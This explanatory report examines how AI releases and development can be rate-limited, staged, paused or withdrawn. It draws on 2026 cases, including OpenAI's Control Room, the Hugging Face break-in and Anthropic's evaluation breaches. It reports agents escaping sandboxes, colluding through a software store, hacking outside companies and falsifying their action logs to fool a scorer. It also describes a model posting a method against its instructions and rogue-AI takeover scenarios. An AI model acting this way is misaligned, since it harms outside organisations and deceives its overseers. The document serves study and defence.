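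Economists call the suspected cause the magnet effect. A trader who expects the market to close has a reason to sell while she still can, and her sale brings the closure nearer. The two Chinese thresholds were so close together that the first halt served as a warning that the second was coming. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, derives the effect in a mathematical model, in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and makes the market more likely to reach it. China's market was already falling for other reasons, so the two bad days don't show how much the rule added to the fall.

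A similar rush can happen whenever people know an opportunity is about to end, as in the dispute over taking nuclear missiles off alert. If the database company announced that it would freeze all its agents after the hundredth deletion of the day, employees with urgent jobs would have a reason to submit them early, and the company would reach the limit sooner. A developer that expected a pause in training might hurry to finish a run before the pause began.

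This objection applies to some delays much more than to others. The magnet effect requires a shared limit or date that people can beat by acting first. When each action starts its own wait, acting early gives no such advantage, because a command issued an hour earlier still waits the full six hours. Package cooldowns and holds on single deletions work this way, so they should not cause a rush. A daily limit on deletions does cause a rush, which the company could reduce by giving each agent its own allowance and restoring it gradually through the day.

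## Staging, pausing and withdrawing AI models

The database company can delay one deletion for a day without affecting anyone else, but the developer of the model behind the company's agent has to decide for all of the developer's customers at once. The developer can choose who gets the model first, and can later slow it down, remove some of its abilities or withdraw it. Most of these decisions can be reversed, but the developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

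### From a rate limit to the power switch

O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out an early framework for correcting a model after its release in *Deployment corrections* (2023). They argued that tests before release cannot find every danger, partly because people keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, such as by connecting it to new tools. They therefore recommended that developers decide in advance how to respond and what will trigger a response, and that they monitor how people use the model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats such corrections as one part of defence in depth, for cases where earlier risk assessments have missed something.

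The table lists the main steps, from mildest to most drastic. O'Brien and colleagues cover all of them except halting training, because their framework begins once a model is in use.

| Step | What the developer does | What reversing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps prompts or tool commands per hour | Lifting the cap |
| Removing a capability | Filters answers, switches off tools, or retrains the model to drop a skill | Minutes for a filter or tool, new training for a lost skill |
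| Restricting users | Bans accounts, or serves only approved customers | Readmitting people, some of whom will have left |
| Withdrawing the model | Closes it to all customers | Restoring the service, after customers' own products may have failed |
| Halting training | Stops the model from learning further | Resuming from the last saved copy |
| Cutting power | Switches off the machines that run the model | Restarting them, without any unsaved work |
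| Destroying the model | Deletes its files or wrecks the hardware | Building it again, unless a copy survives |

None of these steps reverses what the model has already done, such as answering a dangerous question.

O'Brien and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how a mild correction might work. A company raises the number of prompts its customers may send per hour, and agents built on its model become useful for long tasks. Someone then uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services. It needs that list before the incident because vetting thousands of customers during one would take too long.

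In the paper's other hypothetical case, users bypass a model's filters faster than the company can fix them. The company considers keeping the model open to approved customers, but attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. Customers doing safety-critical work switch to less capable systems or human operators, which they can do only if they have kept a substitute ready.

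Withdrawing a model becomes harder as more people depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of releasing it in 2016 because it sent offensive messages, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more reluctant to shut down a model when doing so would break their customers' products and drive those customers to a competitor. A targeted restriction causes less damage, so a developer can use it earlier and on weaker evidence.

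Response time matters here as it does at a guarded site. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, sets a target for monitoring of its research systems to produce an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. The response could therefore take an hour, which is far too long for a case like PocketOS.

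OpenAI has since made the last step much faster. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, published in November, a central service called Control Room can stop any research task within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. The software that runs a model needs permission from Control Room before producing an answer, and Control Room denies permission for stopped tasks. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores each permission for a short time instead of requesting a new one at every step. A second model that monitors training can also trigger a stop, which avoids the half-hour of human deliberation.

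If Control Room breaks down, no model gets permission to run, because otherwise an attacker could remove the safeguard by crashing it. A technical fault can therefore halt research, which may tempt staff to run models outside the system. OpenAI says it checks continuously for models running outside it.

### Published weights

These corrections work because the developer runs the model on computers it controls, and customers only send requests to it. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy, and the developer cannot slow it, filter its answers or switch it off. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

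The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when powerful models run on local hardware, nobody can detect attempts to use them for weapons of mass destruction or enforce guardrails against dangerous answers. A developer may learn of a problem only when the harm becomes public, and even then it can do little more than publish a warning and an improved version, which people can ignore.

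Giving weights only to trusted people reduces the risk of misuse, but the release may still be irreversible. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep control of access and take particular care with partner companies that hold the weights.

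Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it directly, and a hospital with its own copy does not depend on a company that might withdraw the service. But a developer can first offer the model through its own service, learn from some months of use, and publish the weights later. If it publishes them immediately, it cannot go back to offering the model only through its service. The value of keeping options open is therefore a strong reason to wait before publishing weights, but only a weak reason to wait before releasing a hosted model.

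### Learning from a small release

In a staged release, a developer gives access to larger and larger groups, and decides before each stage whether to go ahead. In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to produce fake news, by publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. By August, two recent graduates of Brown University had built and published their own copy of the largest version. OpenAI could not reverse any stage, because it published the weights each time. Staging allowed some months to look for misuse before OpenAI released the most capable version.

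Larger stages can reveal rarer faults. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 10,000. A first group that gives it 1,000 tasks has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the mistake, while a group that gives it 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance. If the developer skipped both stages and customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, the developer should expect about a hundred such mistakes on the first day. Small stages are good at finding common faults, but finding no mistakes in one is only weak evidence that there are no rare ones.

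Limited releases also miss faults that depend on who is using the model. For example, they may not reveal how it could be used for fraud, because the developer's employees probably will not try this and criminals do not apply to join a trial. A wider release changes the mix of users as well as their number, so the developer needs fresh monitoring at each stage.

OpenAI's experience with its model for long-running tasks shows how a restricted stage can help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that only some of the company's staff had access to the model when it took unwanted actions that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and tested new safeguards by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the actions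 they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks when it disclosed the episode on 20 July.

Testing new safeguards on past failures can be misleading, because a monitor designed after those failures will tend to recognise them. It may still miss new ones, which is a reason to keep access limited after resuming. Even the small stage had consequences that OpenAI could not reverse. The model had posted a new training method on a public website against its instructions. Staff quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen the method and used it.

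### A head start for defenders

A model that finds security flaws can help both software defenders and attackers. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers can have an advantage, since exploiting a flaw is often quicker than fixing it on every affected computer. Developers have begun giving such models to defenders first.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that making good use of this period is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of people's hands indefinitely.

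The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the leading closed ones by about four months. If that also holds for hacking skills, defenders have about 17 weeks from when a developer finishes a restricted model until a freely available one matches it. Suppose defenders find a flaw two weeks after getting access, and the software's maker needs six more weeks to write a patch. Half of the remaining unprotected machines then install it every four weeks. The table gives the share of machines still exposed at the end of the 17 weeks.

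| What happens | Machines still exposed |
|---|---|
| Defenders get access at once | 21% |
| Defenders get access after eight weeks of internal testing | 84% |
| Defenders get access at once and the maker patches in three weeks | 13% |

A developer that keeps a model to itself for two months makes the world safer only if it uses that buffer to search for flaws on defenders' behalf. Patching those flaws three weeks sooner helps as much as extending the buffer by three weeks. The lag for any one skill may differ from the average, and the buffer could end immediately if someone stole the restricted model.

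In 2026 two developers tried this with their strongest models. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. The delay was about as long as Epoch's estimated lag for open models, so by June those models may have been close to the level Mythos Preview had reached in February.

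GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that the model can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore gave customers a version that refuses advanced security work and gave the full capabilities to a small group of testers. A programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them.

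On 10 August, days after announcing that Astra would come later, OpenAI gave approved security teams a less restricted version of an older model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many security teams had complained that ordinary models refused legitimate work. OpenAI has also arranged for security firms to use its controlled models on behalf of their clients, so clients benefit without OpenAI having to trust more organisations with access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says that access stays with the approved firm, whose staff agree the limits of each job and check the findings before anyone acts on them.

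Choosing which defenders get early access is difficult. A large bank can use it immediately, while a volunteer who maintains a program the bank depends on may be overlooked. Including more organisations spreads the benefit but gives a thief more accounts to steal. OpenAI sells security services and regards them as an important source of revenue, so it has commercial as well as safety reasons for choosing particular partners.

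Defenders can do little in four months against some dangers. Software makers can often patch a flaw within weeks, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) therefore treats adaptation as a complement to restricting models rather than a replacement. It describes ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage afterwards. Models that pose a biological threat may need longer restrictions because defences take longer to prepare.

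### The pauses of 2026

Until 2026, pausing AI development was mostly something people called for in petitions. In the second half of that year, the two leading American developers paused part of their development work several times.

| When | What stopped | Reason | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed 20 July | Staff access to OpenAI's long-running model | Unwanted actions that tests had missed | Limited access returned after a test of new safeguards |
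| Announced 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | An attack by its agents on another company, and Astra's hacking skills | After two weeks; the largest run on 28 August |
| 20 September | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 1 October, without internet access |
| Late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
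| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | A higher standard for security and alignment | Planned for January 2027 |

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for some of its models. It did not pause pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. It also let smaller experiments continue, partly to collect evidence that larger ones would be safe. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that many Astra tasks would stay paused until OpenAI had moved them to better-protected computers, with safety research going first. The additional monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

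Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Staff fixed these flaws, and OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. This was a much stronger condition for resuming than waiting a fixed number of days, because a breakout attempt could have shown that the environments were not secure.

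METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found ways for agents to escape monitoring. They had not verified the repairs OpenAI reported, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic paused its riskier training environments in August. Claude Fable 5 was also suspended in 2026, though Anthropic had released its successor, Fable 5.2, by 9 November. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a pause that no incident had prompted. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that the company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation.

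Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than a hundred others to follow. It also held back the general release of some newer models. If its safeguards are still inadequate in January, it intends to wait longer.

A developer can stop releasing models but continue to build them. In November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported a debate at both companies about keeping future models inside the laboratory. Such a model could not help criminals unless someone stole it, but it could still misbehave on the developer's own systems, where it might have more access than any customer would give it. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate the risk. People outside would also have less warning, and so less time to adapt.

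### Slowing the whole field

A pause by one company leaves its rivals free to continue, so Amodei wants American law to impose a delay on every developer of leading models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his proposals, which include requiring tests by a government body or an approved third party and letting the authorities block training or release when a model poses an unacceptable risk. A company that trained a much more capable model would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and the authorities could extend that wait.

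The delay is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day delay itself, during which it may use a new model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable.

A fixed wait slows fast development proportionally more than slow development. If a new generation takes 120 days to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by three-quarters. If AI systems cut the building time to ten days, the same wait makes each cycle ten times as long. If each model helped to build the next, a 90-day wait would limit development to about four generations a year, however quickly the systems worked. A 14-day wait could allow 26, which might leave people very little time to understand each one.

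The limit applies only to that chain, so other progress can continue. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. Employees may disagree about whether a project counts as safety research. A better monitoring method, for example, might also make it practical to train a more capable model.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks these measures go in the right direction but are far too weak. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have American developers resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian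 states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. Their disagreement is partly about China, but it also depends on how long the safety problems will take to solve. If a year of careful work is enough, a modest domestic delay could provide much of that time.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, suggests in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI computers, but not consumer devices, would contain a chip that lets them run only if it receives new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so nobody could let one country's computers continue while stopping the rest.

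A three-month training run would take two and a half years with a tenth of the computing power, and 25 years with a hundredth. The cut would be easy to reverse, since the three bodies would only have to start signing again. Buterin, quoted in Windows Central, justifies the slowdown by saying that a year of urgent preparation could be worth a hundred years of ordinary work.

The chip would have to be installed before anyone needed to use it. Computers already in use don't have it, and a government that distrusted the plan could keep those computers or build its own. Coinlive reports that when someone objected that such a cut would need military enforcement, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but thought almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI was difficult. If a dispute or an attack prevented one body from signing, useful AI services would stop all over the world, so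 operators would need some way to keep hospitals and other essential users running. Some people would then try to disguise model training as an essential use.

### Rivals, proof and money

A developer that pauses alone stays ahead only if the pause is shorter than its lead. Two six-week pauses, for example, would use up a three-month lead. If the nearest rival is less careful, pausing may put the most dangerous models in worse hands. This argument is weaker when other developers also pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026 without waiting for a treaty, but each chose the length and scope of its own pause, and they continued to release some products.

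Companies have also made their safety policies depend partly on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας*. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to avoid a meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It faced strong competition, and the commitment was becoming harder to keep at about that time. Nine months later it delayed a training run anyway, so a company can still pause without such a commitment, but outsiders cannot count on it.

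Pauses are hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date, and nobody will see the day pretraining begins. The company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October. Tech Trenches takes this as evidence that the schedule really changed, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. After OpenAI's August pause, critics quoted in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) suspected that a company could cite safety as the reason for pausing a training run that was going badly, and outsiders could not have told the difference.

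To confirm that a company has paused training, an inspector would need records of what each machine was doing, or access to the staff who plan the work. Data on a data centre's electricity use would not be enough, because the company could use the same machines to answer customers' questions during the pause. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators access close to that of employees could provide what an inspector needs, if the company cannot choose which evaluators stay.

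Companies deciding whether to delay a model face financial pressure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the delays as costly, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. Tech Trenches notes that the shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy them that day, so it is impossible to tell how much the announcement contributed, but investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a serious loss. They might react differently to a year's delay. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company trying to set a good example by leading the race also encourages others to race.

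Governments could remove some of this pressure by imposing the same delay on everyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* warns that controls this strong take great effort. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and the limits could be enforced only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training the largest models, but much less of one for running a finished model. A law that delays training is therefore more likely to work than one that tries to recall published weights.

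### Last resorts

O'Brien and colleagues describe decommissioning, an AI counterpart to Hanford's "last ditch" device, in which a company deletes a model's data or physically destroys the equipment that holds it. This makes sense if a copy is too dangerous to keep or if thieves are about to take it, but it also destroys evidence that investigators would need to find out what went wrong. Switching off the machines and locking away the stored model is usually better, because the company can still destroy the model later.

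These measures work only while the developer controls every copy. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a system that has already spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. He examines three options that a country might be able to use alone and at short notice.

- A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a huge area. An American test in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.
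- A global internet shutdown would try to stop copies of the system from communicating and spreading.
- A specialised AI system, built for this one purpose, could hunt the rogue one.

The summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) describes three ways to stop a rogue AI system: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and another AI system built to hunt it. It concludes that none is reliable and that all could do catastrophic damage. The pulse would hit hospitals and water supplies as well as data centres. The internet has no single off switch because it consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks, and a copy of the rogue system on an isolated computer would survive a shutdown. The hunting system would have to be capable enough to defeat its target, which raises the question of who would control it afterwards.

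A government would also have to act before it was sure what was happening. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to work out who or what was behind it. Suppose an alarm has an even chance of being correct, and shutting down the internet would stop a real rogue system one time in five. The government would then need ten shutdowns, on average, to prevent one disaster. More certainty would improve those odds, but waiting for it would give the system more time to spread.

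## Evidence from the 2026 incidents with AI agents

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, faced a small version of the RAND exercise in July 2026. On 16 July, when it disclosed a break-in, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. They were OpenAI's, and OpenAI realised this only on 20 July. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

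### Agents that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one an agent must break into a piece of software through a specific flaw.

The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a store inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

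OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the test includes 198 tasks no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such a task looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in the software store and use flaws in it to reach the internet. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages.

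OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model powered roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved.

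The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that a scoring program would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They report that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool this program. OpenAI's test had no such check, so if this account is right, the agents' mistaken belief in a safeguard helped to cause the attack.

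### Thirteen hours and eight days

The main events, with times in UTC where OpenAI gives them, were these:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and an OpenAI team notices some unauthorised access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff let the tests continue |
| 5 July | After a second alarm, OpenAI takes the store offline and rebuilds it |
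| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal secrets from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm about a break-in to its own systems |
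| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

The agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI's alarm came more than eight days after the first theft. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

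The tests could still have been stopped in time, since the agents were on the internet for just over three days before they took anything from Hugging Face. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm. With the same response time, an alarm would have had to come by around 11 p.m. on 10 July for OpenAI to begin stopping the tests before the agents took anything.

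OpenAI says its current monitoring, which covers the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That would have been early enough to stop the break-in if staff had acted on the alert.

OpenAI had not acted on the alarm of 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but an alarm about hacking may have looked normal during a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

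A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed a login that many tests shared, and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July. Less than two days after the new store came online, agents found another route to the internet.

Rebuilding the store rolled back only part of the system. It erased the agents' messages, but the research model kept the habits it had learned in training. The model had trained during weeks when agents were misusing the store, and training had sometimes rewarded them for exploiting their surroundings. The people leading incident response also did not realize how much the agents were communicating, so they treated the problem as a set of software flaws.

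### One software store behind several barriers

OpenAI meant to keep its agents away from the internet, from each other and from the rest of its network. Each of these three barriers had an opening for the software store, so flaws in the store weakened all three. Counting the barriers would not have revealed this shared weakness, just as counting the generators at Fukushima would not have revealed theirs.

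The agents' own judgement might have been another layer, but they were copies of only two models, so they tended to make the same decision. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 per cent joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They wanted to help the other agents and expected the results to be useful. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the study posted on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that refused to take part.

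The filters were switched off on the assumption that the sandbox would hold, which left the sandbox and its network rules as nearly the only safeguard. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and their tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions for its customers, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Like OpenAI's earlier test on past failures, these results provide little evidence about new attacks.

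Monitoring depends on records that an agent cannot change. The Replit agent was mistaken about whether anyone could restore the database, but OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. All of these were small and easy to recognise, though the researchers could not rule out that they had missed more skilful attempts. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people, and OpenAI says that its graders and monitors still received accurate logs.

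OpenAI concluded that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation have to be independent. It removed the store from the test environment and now puts two network barriers around risky tests, one at the sandbox and one at the wider group of machines. It is also adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. However, OpenAI designs and configures both barriers, and nobody has published a measurement of how often they would fail together.

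### What held, and what OpenAI and Hugging Face could restore

Several smaller safeguards worked. Permission limits at Hugging Face stopped one GPT-5.6 Sol agent from reading further secrets. Agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the proposal was closed without being merged. They also planted a doctored file in OpenAI's software store, but OpenAI found no sign that any other task had used it.

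Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to separate signals from noise, detected the intrusion. But most of the attack took place over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a daily count of the actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, and about 94 per cent of them happened before 13 July, the day access ended. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

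Even the slowdown on 12 July may have had nothing to do with a safeguard. Around 01:30 many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process stopped them, but do not know what it was. If the agents had kept running, Hugging Face might have lost more before it cut off access.

One safeguard, the filters on commercial language models, delayed Hugging Face's response to the incident. The company wanted language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which contained real attack commands. Commercial models refused because their filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff instead ran an open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours work that normally takes days.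 The company advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

Hugging Face could rebuild the compromised machines and replace stolen passwords and keys. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. But agents had downloaded four of its private code repositories, and nobody can undo that. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, which Schneier reproduces, the only customer content lost was five datasets connected with hacking tests, some of which agents had copied to public pages.

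The alarm of 19 July concerned agents that had broken out of their sandbox at OpenAI, some of which had reused keys that earlier agents left in the store. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models and locked away their weights. Six days later it found another copy still running. Withdrawing the models took more than a week even though OpenAI controlled all the machines involved.

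### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. The earliest cases dated from April, so the records had existed for about three months before anyone searched them for this problem.

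Anthropic ran these tests with an outside company, Irregular. Each test set the model a fictional hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access. In fact the machines were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three different reactions:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but carried on. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
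- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry. It had considered whether the internet was real and noted that publishing would then be wrong, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Several safeguards in this case depended on the false belief that the tests were sealed off. Anthropic had left out its usual filters and monitoring to measure what the models could do, which was safe only if that belief was true. The statement in the prompt, which should have been harmless, also gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the test. The models still had their safety training, but it could not help much while they believed that nobody could get hurt. Checking the connection before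 each test would have protected against this, and naming the permitted targets in the prompt might have too.

PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, which limited the damage to 15 systems. The checks did not depend on Anthropic's belief about the test. Anyone who waited a day before installing new packages would have been unaffected. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that installs packages to scan them for malicious code. The company's scanner was itself a safeguard, but it ran the package, which stole credentials that the model used to get further into the company's systems.

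Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the breaches. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. They could change their stolen credentials, but by then other people or programs could have had months to use them.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the research model, its newest, was the one that stopped. It also warns that the three cases were not a controlled comparison. The models faced different exercises. The research model had also already broken in before it stopped, so even in the best case the model's judgement limited the damage but did not prevent it.

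### A government portal, a maintainer and a stopped run

Detection was also slow in a case involving a web portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access and at least ten days after the discovery. An organisation that does not know about a breach cannot respond by changing its passwords or checking its records, so a developer that gives notice late also delays the victim's response.

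In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project. The project's maintainer, who was outside the test, reviewed the code like any other submission and rejected it. The maintainer's review is a good example of an independent safeguard, because the testers' mistake about where the agent could go did not make the maintainer less careful.

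The 19 unsanctioned actions were concentrated in ten runs. If the institute had stopped each of those runs right after its first unsanctioned action, it would have prevented at most nine of the 19. Only a safeguard that worked before the action could have stopped the other ten, because each was the first in its run.

On 20 September a research model at OpenAI reached the internet during training, and OpenAI stopped the run. The wider pause came later. The first layer had failed again, two months after the company began rebuilding its network barriers. In June, staff had seen agents misusing the store and let the test continue, so stopping the run in September was an improvement, though one case does not show that staff would intervene every time.

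The table sets the cases side by side. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Case | Barrier that failed | Who or what detected it | Delay before detection | Response | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software store, 26 June | Limits on agents' permissions | Monitoring tool | About a day | Tests continued; store rebuilt from 5 July | Model kept its habits |
| Hugging Face attack, seen from Hugging Face | Checks on uploaded datasets | AI-assisted monitoring | Less than three days | Access cut, machines rebuilt, credentials replaced | Private data and code copied |
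| Hugging Face attack, seen from OpenAI | Isolation of the tests | Monitoring tool, through another break-in | Eight days | Tests stopped, models locked away | The same |
| Anthropic's two direct break-ins | Isolation, missing from the start | Review of old records | About three months for the earliest | Tests stopped; notices sent on 27 July | Credentials and data taken |
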